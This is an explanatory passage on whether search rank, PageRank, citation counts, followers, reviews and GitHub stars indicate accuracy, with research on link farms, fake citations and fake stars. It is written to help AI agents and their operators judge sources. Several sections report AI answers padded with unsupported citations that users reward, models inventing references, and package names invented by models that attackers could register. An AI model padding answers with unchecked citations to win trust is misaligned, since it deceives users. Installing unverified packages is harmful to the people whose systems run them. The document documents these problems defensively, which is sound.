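Browser makers also tested whether people used the stronger signal, extended validation, which browsers once marked by showing the company's name in green beside the site's address. In a very large field experiment, Thompson and colleagues (*The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019) removed this label for some Chrome users, and most measures of behaviour did not change. If users had relied on the label, more of them should have left the page or decided not to enter a password or card number. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar later that year.

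Chrome then replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023. Google's research in 2021 had found that only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and many took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy. Google explained that nearly all phishing sites used encryption, so they displayed the padlock too.

Certificates also serve as public records. Since 2018 Chrome has accepted new certificates only if the issuer enters them in open logs, where anyone can look up when a domain first received one. Investigators used certificate and registration data to connect the 37 sites in the network that included the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, and found that all but one were registered within eight minutes. An agent could run the same search on an unfamiliar site, though an operator could defeat it by registering the domains weeks apart.

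## Does a high search rank mean that a page is accurate?

A high search rank is at best weak evidence that a page is accurate. Search engines order pages by how well they match the query and by signs of popularity and quality, but they don't check most of the claims on them. In small studies from 2005, health sites with many links from other sites tended to follow medical guidelines better than sites with few. In 2022 and 2023, however, the product reviews nearest the top of search results had the most sales links and the most repetitive text. A high rank has also meant different things over time, because spammers have spent thirty years learning to fake whatever search engines measure, and the engines have responded by changing what they measure.

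### What PageRank counts

Links between pages set Google apart from earlier search engines. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), presented Google as a prototype with a database of at least 24 million pages. It scored each page with a formula called PageRank:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the total number of pages, and the sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. The formula describes a person who clicks at random, following a link on the current page 85% of the time and jumping to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time this person would spend on it. Each score depends on the others, so a program starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the order of the pages stops changing.

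PageRank treats a link as a vote. The vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. The formula ignores why somebody made the link, so a doctor who links to a quack's page to rebut it raises the quack's score. It also gives every page, even a worthless one, a minimum score of (1 − d)/N, part of which the page passes on through its links.

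### A thousand worthless pages

A link farm exploits that minimum score. Suppose a spammer publishes a thousand pages that nobody else links to, each of which links only to the page the spammer wants to promote. With d = 0.85, each farm page has a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85% of it, or 0.1275/N. Together they add 127.5/N to the target's score, which is 850 times the 0.15/N it would have with no incoming links.

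If the target also links back to all thousand pages, some of its score returns to it. This raises its score to about 460/N, or nearly 3,070 times the minimum.

This simplified calculation ignores the slight increase in N from the new pages and assumes that the search engine indexes every farm page and doesn't discount any of the links. PageRank was also only one factor in Google's ranking, so a high score did not guarantee a high position for a given query.

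A farm of this size would not have matched the most famous sites either. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, analysed 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine by August 2003. The top 86 sites held 5% of all PageRank, so they scored on average roughly 18,000 times as high as a typical site would if PageRank were shared equally. A farm whose target doesn't link back would need about 140,000 pages to reach that level. But a single link from a high-scoring page can replace hundreds of farm pages. A page with a score of 1,000/N and ten links passes on 85/N through each link, as much as 667 farm pages would. Spammers therefore had a reason to buy or plant links on popular pages.

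### Hidden words, planted links and Google bombs

In the 1990s, search engines relied heavily on the words on a page. Spammers responded by filling pages with popular search terms, a practice called keyword stuffing. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe pornography sites that added thousands of these terms, often in invisible text, to attract people searching for something else.

PageRank was harder to fake because it used links from other people's pages. In a 1998 report, Page, Brin and two Stanford colleagues recognised that a business could buy links on important sites, but thought the problem "seems well under control" because links cost money. That cost turned out to be low. By 2004 spammers were running link farms and posting links on unmoderated message boards. They also built "honey pots", pages that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix manuals, but also contained hidden links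 to spam. Honest people who linked to the manuals unknowingly raised the spam's score.

In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN announced support for a `nofollow` label, which tells a search engine not to count a link as a vote. Blog software could add it automatically to every link in a comment, so spammers gained less from posting links there.

Search engines used anchor text, the clickable words of a link, as a description of the linked page, and pranksters and political campaigners exploited this. In late 2003, bloggers coordinated to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography. The biography became Google's top result for that phrase, although the phrase did not appear on the page. Google announced in January 2007 that it had changed its algorithm to reduce the effect of such campaigns, known as "Google bombs".

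### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank in 2004. It gives a starting score only to a few sites that a person has checked, instead of giving every page a minimum score. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so trust can spread from the checked sites through their links.

The researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed to find sites from which a reader could reach many others, and kept the top 25,000. Many were spam sites that had copied a whole web directory, so the researchers discarded any site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 by hand and chose 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and have an identifiable organisation, such as a university or company, in control of its content.

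They then ran the PageRank formula in its normal direction, but divided the (1 − d) share equally among the 178 seeds and gave every other site a starting score of zero. A link farm that no trusted site links to therefore has no score to pass on, however many pages it has.

To test the method, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided the list into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total score. They sampled 50 sites from each band. They could classify 748 of these 1,000 sites, and 135 of the 748 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest band and peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five bands contained almost no spam. The lead author classified all the sampled sites, which the team acknowledged could have biased the results.

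TrustRank disadvantages new and little-known sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and those that weren't seeds scored zero whether they were good or bad. Spam could still gain trust through a link from a good site, for example on a message board. TrustRank also favoured topics with many seeds, so *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 refinement, calculated trust separately for each topic.

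In this research, "good" meant only that a site was not trying to deceive search engines, whether or not its claims were true.

### Content farms, paid links and machine-written text

Around 2010, companies known as content farms published huge numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. Demand Media, the best known, used software to work out which questions would attract advertising and paid freelancers about $15 an article. The articles were original and appeared on large sites, so they scored well on both words and links. In February 2011 Google released an update, later known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google had asked outside testers questions such as whether they would give a site their credit card number, and designed the update to reproduce their judgements. The update added a measure of how trustworthy a site seemed to people, which the studies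 of visible cues showed to be a poor guide to accuracy.

Meanwhile, the market in paid links had grown. In the same month, the *New York Times* reported that the department store J.C. Penney had ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "area rugs" over the holiday season, helped by links on thousands of mostly unrelated pages. Penney said it had not authorised the links. Google penalised the store, and within about two hours one of its first-place results had fallen to 71st.

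Google's Penguin update, in April 2012, automated such penalties for keyword stuffing and bought or exchanged links. It noticeably affected about 3% of English queries. A business could now try to get a rival penalised by pointing bad links at the rival's site. In 2016 Google changed Penguin to ignore spam links instead of demoting the whole site.

Language models then made content farm articles almost free to produce. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs write them. Google later said that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. An independent study of an overlapping period, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in Google's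 results. Both findings can be true, since Google counted poor content and the study averaged over whole domains. An average can also hide a large change for a few kinds of query.

Spammers meanwhile moved to sites that Google was favouring. The search consultant Lily Ray told Fortune (2024) that they were putting links on Reddit, LinkedIn, Google Docs and Google Maps, among others. Some exploited the search pages of reputable sites, which can repeat whatever text a visitor enters. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) reports that when "USA diploma" was searched in Chinese on Google on September 26, 2023, the top 20 results were all such pages promoting fake certificates.

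Google is still issuing countermeasures, including spam updates in August and September 2026 (*User First Intelligence*, 2026). Spam aimed at AI answers doesn't need a human reader, as *GEOHunter* (2026) points out, whereas older spam also had to persuade a person who visited the page.

### Are popular health sites more accurate?

Links predicted accuracy in the study of carpal tunnel sites by Frické, Fallis and colleagues. In an earlier survey, from 2002, researchers divided the top 200 Google results for "breast cancer" into more and less popular groups. Sites with a higher Google rank more often described ongoing clinical trials (27% against 12%) and addressed patients' emotional and social adjustment (48% against 23%). But popular sites were no more likely to name their authors, give references, show how recent the content was or disclose who was behind the site. The researchers called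 these features "quality", but such features have predicted accuracy poorly elsewhere. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether the popular sites were more accurate, although it seems to contradict the carpal tunnel study.

*Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) compared the PageRank scores of 24 depression sites with the quality of their content. The sample included three sites at each score from 0 to 7 on the scale that Google then displayed to users. Two experts scored each site by how many of 20 statements from an evidence-based treatment guideline it correctly endorsed. The average was only 3.6. The correlation between PageRank and the guideline score was 0.59, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

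A correlation of 0.59 means that PageRank accounted for about 35% of the variation in guideline scores. With only 24 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.80. Organisations' sites averaged 6.1 on the guideline and individuals' sites 1.5, so PageRank may have predicted scores partly by separating organisations' sites from individuals', a distinction an agent could often make from the page itself. As in other health studies, a site could also score low just because it was short.

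The correlation would probably be lower among the results an agent receives. The researchers chose sites with every PageRank score from 0 to 7, whereas a search engine has already removed most of the unpopular ones. If only sites with scores of 5 to 7 remained, the standard correction for a narrower range would reduce the correlation from 0.59 to about 0.25, and PageRank would account for only about 6% of the variation. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter.

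Griffiths, Tang and colleagues (2005), in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, repeated the test on 30 other sites, six from each of five PageRank bands. The correlation was 0.23 and not statistically significant, but it was 0.61 without the sites that had a PageRank of zero. Some sites with few links evidently had better content than their PageRank would predict, so an agent should not treat a lack of popularity as strong evidence against a page. A program that scored the sites' text did better than PageRank.

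These studies tested a link score that Google stopped showing the public in 2016, and today's rankings use many other signals. More recently, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025) put 150 of TREC's health questions to four search engines. The results gave the correct answer for only 50% to 70% of the questions. When they failed, it was often because the pages didn't answer the question. A page can rank high because it is about the right illness without answering the question that was asked.

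A page's rank also depends on which other pages are available. When few reliable pages exist for a query, which is called a "data void", the top result may be a poor page ranked above other poor pages. Google used to put a warning banner above some results of this kind. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that of 301 queries that had a banner in October 2023, 154 no longer had one when they were repeated in March 2024. On average, only 35.7% of the pages returned for a query the first time appeared again. The accuracy of most of those pages probably did not change in five months, so much of this turnover must have had other causes.

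### Product reviews near the top

Reviewers who use affiliate links have a strong reason to pursue a high rank, because they are paid when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" repeatedly from August 2022 to September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by matching words.

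| | Google, via Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Most frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of the pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links. The commercial engines returned more of these pages partly because they were better at finding reviews. More than half of their results looked like reviews, compared with 39% of ChatNoir's. But ChatNoir's lower spam rate also suggests that spammers target the signals that large engines use, and that a simple engine nobody tries to game avoids much of the spam.

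Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, more repetitive wording and simpler text. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but the researchers averaged many thousands of pages at each of 20 positions, which largely cancels out differences between individual pages. They stress that affiliate links can't predict the rank of any single page. They also didn't test the products, so their results don't show whether top-ranked reviews were less accurate.

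Several spam sites disappeared after Google's updates of August and September 2022, but pages with affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates. Some spam sites had begun as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists of products, so an agent that relied on a site's past rank would have missed the switch.

Optimising a page to raise its search rank is not in itself a sign of bad content. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites an analysis in which at least 58% of more than 250,000 search results showed definite signs of optimisation. Hospitals and newspapers also want readers, so an agent that avoided optimised pages would miss many good ones.

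### Readers follow the order

People tend to choose results near the top even when a better one is further down. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eye movements as they used Google results. One group saw the normal order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured higher positions, even when the descriptions there were less relevant. The students who saw reversed lists examined the results more closely but still did worse at the tasks.

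Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, found that people are partly biased towards results at the top of the list. Thirty science students in Dublin answered computing questions with a simulated Google that sometimes reversed the order of its results. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks when it came first and 10% when it came last. The tenth result's share rose from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. A separate group of students who ranked shuffled results largely agreed with Google's order, so the better results were not hard to recognise.

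*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reports a 2016 replication with 25 German students. A result's position influenced where the students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance mattered more for what they clicked. About half still found and clicked Google's top result when it was at the bottom of the page. However, many of the students studied library science and may have been better at searching than most people.

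Clicking on a page is also different from believing it. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reported three online experiments in which participants rated search results about Covid-19. Rank was unrelated to how much they trusted accurate information, and they strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high.

Still, a page's rank may come partly from its earlier rank. Keane and colleagues warn that if a search engine learns from clicks, a page at the top stays there because its position attracts more clicks. Links can have the same effect, as noted earlier.

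### Do language models favour earlier documents?

The order of pages affects some language models, but the effect varies by model and task. In the HealthContradict test described earlier, GPT-4o did better when the correct page came before the incorrect one, while Meditron3-8B was almost unaffected by the order.

With longer lists, models have been least accurate when the answer is in a document near the middle. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave 20 documents to GPT-3.5 Turbo, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was about 76% when that document came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. With no documents, the model answered 56% correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth document. That model is now more than three years old, and newer ones handle long inputs much better.

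Shopping agents also respond to position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) moved products around on a mock shopping page. All the models they tested favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. A seller who knew which model a customer used could benefit from these differences.

The effect of a passage's position may be smaller when an agent works from ordinary search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for the question. The study found that good retrieval systems put misleading passages near the top along with useful ones, so a model's preference for certain positions strengthened or weakened the influence of both kinds. Overall, position made little difference to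 accuracy, and arranging the passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them.

This should not reassure an operator whose agent faces spammers. A spammer who gets a false page to the top can benefit from the model's preference for top results on that query, even if the effect averages out over thousands of ordinary queries. Shuffling the results before the model reads them easily removes this advantage, but it also discards the relevance information in the search engine's ranking.

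### What an agent inherits from its search engine

Even a model with no preference for earlier documents is affected by the search engine's errors, because it reads only what the engine returns. Suppose that 20 pages answer a question and 14 are accurate. If the search tool returned five at random, three or four would usually be accurate. But if spammers have pushed four inaccurate pages into the top five, the agent sees only one accurate page. It could weigh all five carefully, in any order, and still conclude that most sources support the wrong answer. Sending a reworded query to the same engine may return the same spam.

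The agent can't see which factors the search engine used to rank a page, so it can't discount the part of the rank that came from fame or from bought links the engine hasn't detected.

Search engines make different errors, so the operator's choice of engine matters. In the product-review searches, spam sites made up a much larger share of the most frequent sites on Bing and DuckDuckGo than on Google. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* describes research in which Yandex and DuckDuckGo consistently returned misinformation among the top results for conspiracy-related searches. Using two engines helps only if they make different mistakes. An agent would gain very little from searching both Bing and DuckDuckGo, because Bevendorff and colleagues found their results extremely similar, even though DuckDuckGo says it draws on many sources.

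An agent may not receive the same order of results that a person would see. According to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence*, Google has been serving altered results since September 2026 to programs it suspects of tracking sites' ranks, replacing some of the tracked sites with social media and forums. Estimates of the share of affected pages range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking service. If a search tool collects Google's results in a similar way, its agent could also receive altered pages, with no sign of the change in the list.

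## What do citation counts, followers and stars show?

Citation counts, follower counts and star ratings measure attention, which often goes to work that is surprising, fashionable or well advertised, whether or not it is correct. In psychology and economics, a paper's citation count is of little or no use for predicting whether its result will hold up when the study is repeated. Medicine and machine learning may be exceptions. Citations, followers and stars are also cheap to fake, and vendors sell them in bulk.

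### What a citation records

An author may cite a paper because they used its method, dispute its result, want to do a colleague a favor or copied a reference that everyone in the field includes. A citation count counts all of these equally, much as PageRank counts a critic's link as a vote. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, list other influences on citation counts that have little to do with quality, such as the length of a paper's title, a colon in the title and the size of the author's social network.

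Surprising results attract attention, but they are less likely to be true. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers with surprising results, of which 35 are right, and 100 with ordinary results, of which 60 are right. If 40 of the surprising papers and 10 of the ordinary ones become highly cited, regardless of whether they are right, then about 20 of those 50 papers will be right, or 40%, compared with 47.5% for the field as a whole. High citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, so it counts slightly against a paper.

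### Do highly cited papers replicate?

Replicating a study means testing its claim again with new data. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim, but it is a check that doesn't depend on the original paper's popularity. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts with the results of three large replication projects. They used 80 papers for which experts had also bet on the replication outcome.

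| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Replicated | Later citations of failed papers that mention a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 41 | 16 | 12% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 | 9% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 15% |

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated. (The paper's phrase "cited 153 times less" means 153 fewer citations, not a 153-fold gap.) The difference was about 16 citations a year and remained after the failed replications were published. Only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure, so an agent that read the citing papers would usually not learn of it.

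The experts' bets predicted the replication results fairly well, and the papers the experts expected to fail also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but did not test this explanation.

Carol Ting, quoted in a 2024 blog post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, questioned the finding because it treats every non-significant replication as proof of a false original. A replication can also fail by chance or because it differs from the original experiment. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also compared effect sizes, which avoids classifying each replication as a success or failure. The result was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

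*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reran the analysis with six combinations of data and statistical model, and none showed more citations for papers that had failed to replicate. The data files contained 139 entries, and Raff could not work out which 80 the original researchers had used, even with their help.

Raff also argued that the original statistical model was unsuitable because it assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance over 500,000. This objection is weaker, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for extra variation. But the standard deviation is still about 710, so the average citation counts of two random groups of 40 papers would typically differ by around 160 by chance. The original finding therefore depends heavily on how the analysis adjusts for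 differences between fields.

Raff's own model followed citations year by year and estimated each field separately. Citations showed no relationship with replication in economics, psychology or the general social science papers, but in medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated had more citations. The machine learning sample came from papers Raff had tried to reproduce, many chosen out of personal interest, so it may not represent the field.

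Dougherty and Horne used a larger set of 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Their data were about 13 times as likely if citations were unrelated to replication as if they were related. Papers seemed somewhat less likely to replicate if their journal had a high impact factor (a measure of how often its recent articles are cited), but the evidence for this was very weak.

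The same researchers checked 45,144 articles for statistical errors that changed whether a result counted as significant. Articles with at least one such error had slightly more citations than articles without (52 versus 47). Journal rank was a better signal, with the error rate falling from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest. Neither difference is large enough to help an agent judge an individual paper.

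### Newer evidence, and evidence from other fields

SCORE, the largest recent project, published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 journals and succeeded with 49.3% of the papers. An agent that finds an unreplicated result from one of these fields should start by assuming roughly even odds that it would replicate.

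*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared SCORE's tests of repeatability with other possible signs of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.08, so the typical sign accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This is only indirect evidence about citations, but it makes a strong general-purpose shortcut for judging credibility seem unlikely. People who studied the claims did much better. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted replication correctly 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective.

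The record in medicine is more encouraging. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis examined 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven and found weaker effects for another seven. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found that newer studies held up better than earlier estimates suggested, but only 24 of its 89 studies had a suitable replication. In cancer biology, *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps* reported that fully replicated studies had more citations in patents and policy documents than those that partly replicated or failed to replicate. Patent citations may be better evidence than ordinary ones because a company that builds on a result has to make it work.

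Journal prestige has a mixed record as a sign of accuracy in biology. Lemaitre, Polpeka and colleagues assessed 1,006 claims about fruit fly immunity, from papers published between 1959 and 2011, in *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility*. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Majority of fruit fly immunity studies can be replicated, huge analysis finds* that other work had verified 60% of the claims, and that many of the failures were in prestigious journals. The link between prestige and failure was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for other factors, such as the ranking of the authors' university.

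There is therefore little evidence that language models' preference for journals with a high h5-index helps them choose between two papers from serious journals. That preference may still help an agent avoid fake journals. Almost all the replication projects sampled well-known journals, so their results can't show whether citations separate real research from junk. Similarly, a link score is less informative about sites that a search engine has already filtered.

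### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious error or fraud, which is a clear warning to readers. Retraction reduces how often other papers cite the work, but many still cite it without mentioning the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited retracted work after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and colleagues earlier followed a clinical trial report retracted for falsified data. Of 112 later citations whose context they could analyse, 107 did not mention the retraction.

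A retracted paper's citation count includes citations from both before and after the retraction. If a paper collects 200 citations before its retraction and 50 afterwards, its count is 250, and an agent that ranks by citation count alone places it above a sound paper with 100.

AI tools have also overlooked retractions. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or errors. The model had no search tool, so information about them could only have come from its training data. Tools that search can also fail to flag retractions. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported asking four AI research products about 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning.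 Consensus then added retraction data from several sources and cited only five in a later test.

An agent can look up a paper in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, the registry for most papers' identifiers, made free in 2023. The database lists titles and authors as well as identifiers, so an agent can also check an old copy on an author's website that has neither an identifier nor a retraction notice.

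### Inventing a famous scientist

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, invented an author called Ike Antkare. He used SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers, to write about a hundred documents that cited one another. He then put them online where Google Scholar, a free index of research documents from across the web, would find them. Antkare soon had a higher h-index on Google Scholar than Albert Einstein. His was 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each.

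The arithmetic favours the faker. If *n* documents each cite all the others, they produce

n × (n − 1) citations

and give their author an h-index of n − 1. Ten documents produce 90 citations and a hundred produce 9,900, so ten times the work yields 110 times the citations.

Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues used the same weakness to raise the citation counts of real researchers. They made six documents from text on their research group's website, translated them with Google Translate and credited them to a fictitious author. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group. In April 2012 they uploaded the documents to a page at the University of Granada. Google Scholar indexed them within a month and added 774 citations. This also raised the counts of the group's co-authors and of the journals that had published the papers.

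Citations are easy to fake on an index that counts any uploaded document, because nobody has to accept the document first. To get a citation into a journal, a forger must write a paper that passes review, pay a corrupt editor or find a cooperative author. On an open index, the forger needs only a file that looks like a paper and a site that the index crawls. Language models have made that file easier to write than it was in Labbé's time.

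### Buying citations

Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, combined both approaches. They invented an author, had ChatGPT write 20 papers that cited one another, and posted them on sites for unreviewed research. Google Scholar counted 380 citations, the number the formula gives. The team then contacted a vendor it had found while investigating suspicious profiles and bought 50 citations for $300, or $6 each.

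Scopus and Web of Science, the main commercial indexes, choose which journals to include. This makes citations harder to fake, but the vendor still placed some in journals that Scopus indexed. In 2023 Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, left more than 1,000 researchers off its annual list of highly cited scientists because of suspected misconduct. It also dropped the entire mathematics category, because the field is small and a few extra citations can lift someone into the top group.

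A publisher can also add citations that don't appear in the article. When a journal registers an article with Crossref, it submits the reference list as a separate data file, and some indexes count citations from that file. Besançon and colleagues compared these files with the articles in three journals from one publisher. At least 5,978 of 65,836 references (9%) were in the files but not in the articles, and these extra references mainly benefited two researchers. An agent can detect them only by comparing the registered data with the article's text.

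### Followers and reviews

Social media attention is even cheaper to buy. In 2019 researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga spent €300 with sellers of fake engagement on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, and about four fifths of these were still online four weeks later. Buying followers would therefore be a cheap way to fool an agent that used follower counts to choose between two unknown accounts.

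De Langhe and colleagues (2016) found that average customer ratings on Amazon were a poor guide to quality, even though reviewers have supposedly used the product. They compared ratings for 1,272 products with laboratory test scores from the American magazine *Consumer Reports*. In a random pair, the product with the higher customer rating also had the better test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Customers may care about qualities that laboratories don't measure, such as appearance, but an agent choosing a child's car seat should not treat a half-star difference as evidence of safety.

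Sellers buy reviews too. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) monitored Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds in exchange for five-star reviews, and found about 1,500 products promoted this way. Ratings and sales rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission has banned fake reviews and the sale of fake followers to people who want to exaggerate their influence for commercial purposes, but the rule doesn't remove fakes that are already online.

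### Stars on GitHub

GitHub hosts most open-source software, in collections of files called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, and developers often consider the number of stars when choosing software. A coding agent that searches GitHub also receives this number. Choosing a bad repository can cause more harm than giving a wrong answer, because the agent may run the code.

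*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Its program, StarScout, looked for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. It also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred ten or more of the same repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each one within the same 30 days. Sellers of fake stars find the group pattern hard to avoid because they have to deliver many stars by a promised date from a limited supply of accounts.

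StarScout flagged about 6 million stars. Innocent repositories also receive some fake stars, probably because fake accounts try to look normal, so the team kept only repositories with a suspicious burst of stars. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. StarScout also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. Some of the flagged repositories may still be innocent.

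Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of a month's stars, but in July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake campaign. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so if an agent required 100 stars, a forger could meet that requirement with one purchase.

Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were mainly malware. One that the team inspected before it was deleted had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. Its description suggested a blockchain application, but the code stole cryptocurrency.

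Most of the flagged repositories failed other checks. Only 78 reached GitHub's list of trending projects, and only 229 had a linked package in a registry, such as npm or PyPI, from which developers install software with one command. About 70% of those packages were not used by any other package. An agent that installs from a registry and checks how many projects use a package is therefore less exposed to fakes than one that chooses code on GitHub by star count. Fake accounts also rarely reported bugs or proposed changes, which take more effort to imitate than starring a repository.

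Buying stars did little to attract real users. A 1% rise in fake stars was followed by a 0.07% rise in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the rise associated with real stars. After two months the relationship turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and careless developers may both buy stars and write poor software. Malware authors may not care about the long-term effect, since 84% of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days.

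### Do readers trust an answer because it has references?

An AI answer's citations are a proxy signal for its reader, and they seem to raise trust even when the sources don't support the answer. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

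Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also found that reference links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of about 24,000 paired conversations with AI search products, found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that did not support the claim. Training a model on these preferences could therefore reward it for adding references that users don't check.

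### References to works that don't exist

Invented references appeared in papers before chatbots existed. An Elsevier guide for authors used a made-up paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show how to format a reference. The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing found nearly 400 citations to it in Web of Science. Authors who had used the template probably left many of them in.

Language models made citations to nonexistent works much more common. Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write 84 short papers without a search tool and checked the 636 works they cited. Of the works GPT-3.5 cited, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4.

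Search has reduced the problem but not ended it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the system. The researchers classed a broken address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all the cited addresses were invented. They call these figures a lower bound, but the figures could be too high, because a real page that the archive missed would also count as invented.

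Longer lists of sources were not more reliable. Google's deep research agent, which writes long reports, gave about 113 web addresses per question and had the highest share of invented ones, at 13.3%. OpenAI's equivalent gave 41, of which 3.5% were invented. In a separate test on expert questions, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in healthcare and medicine did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

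An attacker can also publish something under a name that a model invented. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that almost a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The models often repeated the same invented name, so an attacker could register a package under that name and wait for an agent to install it. The package would then pass any check of whether it exists.

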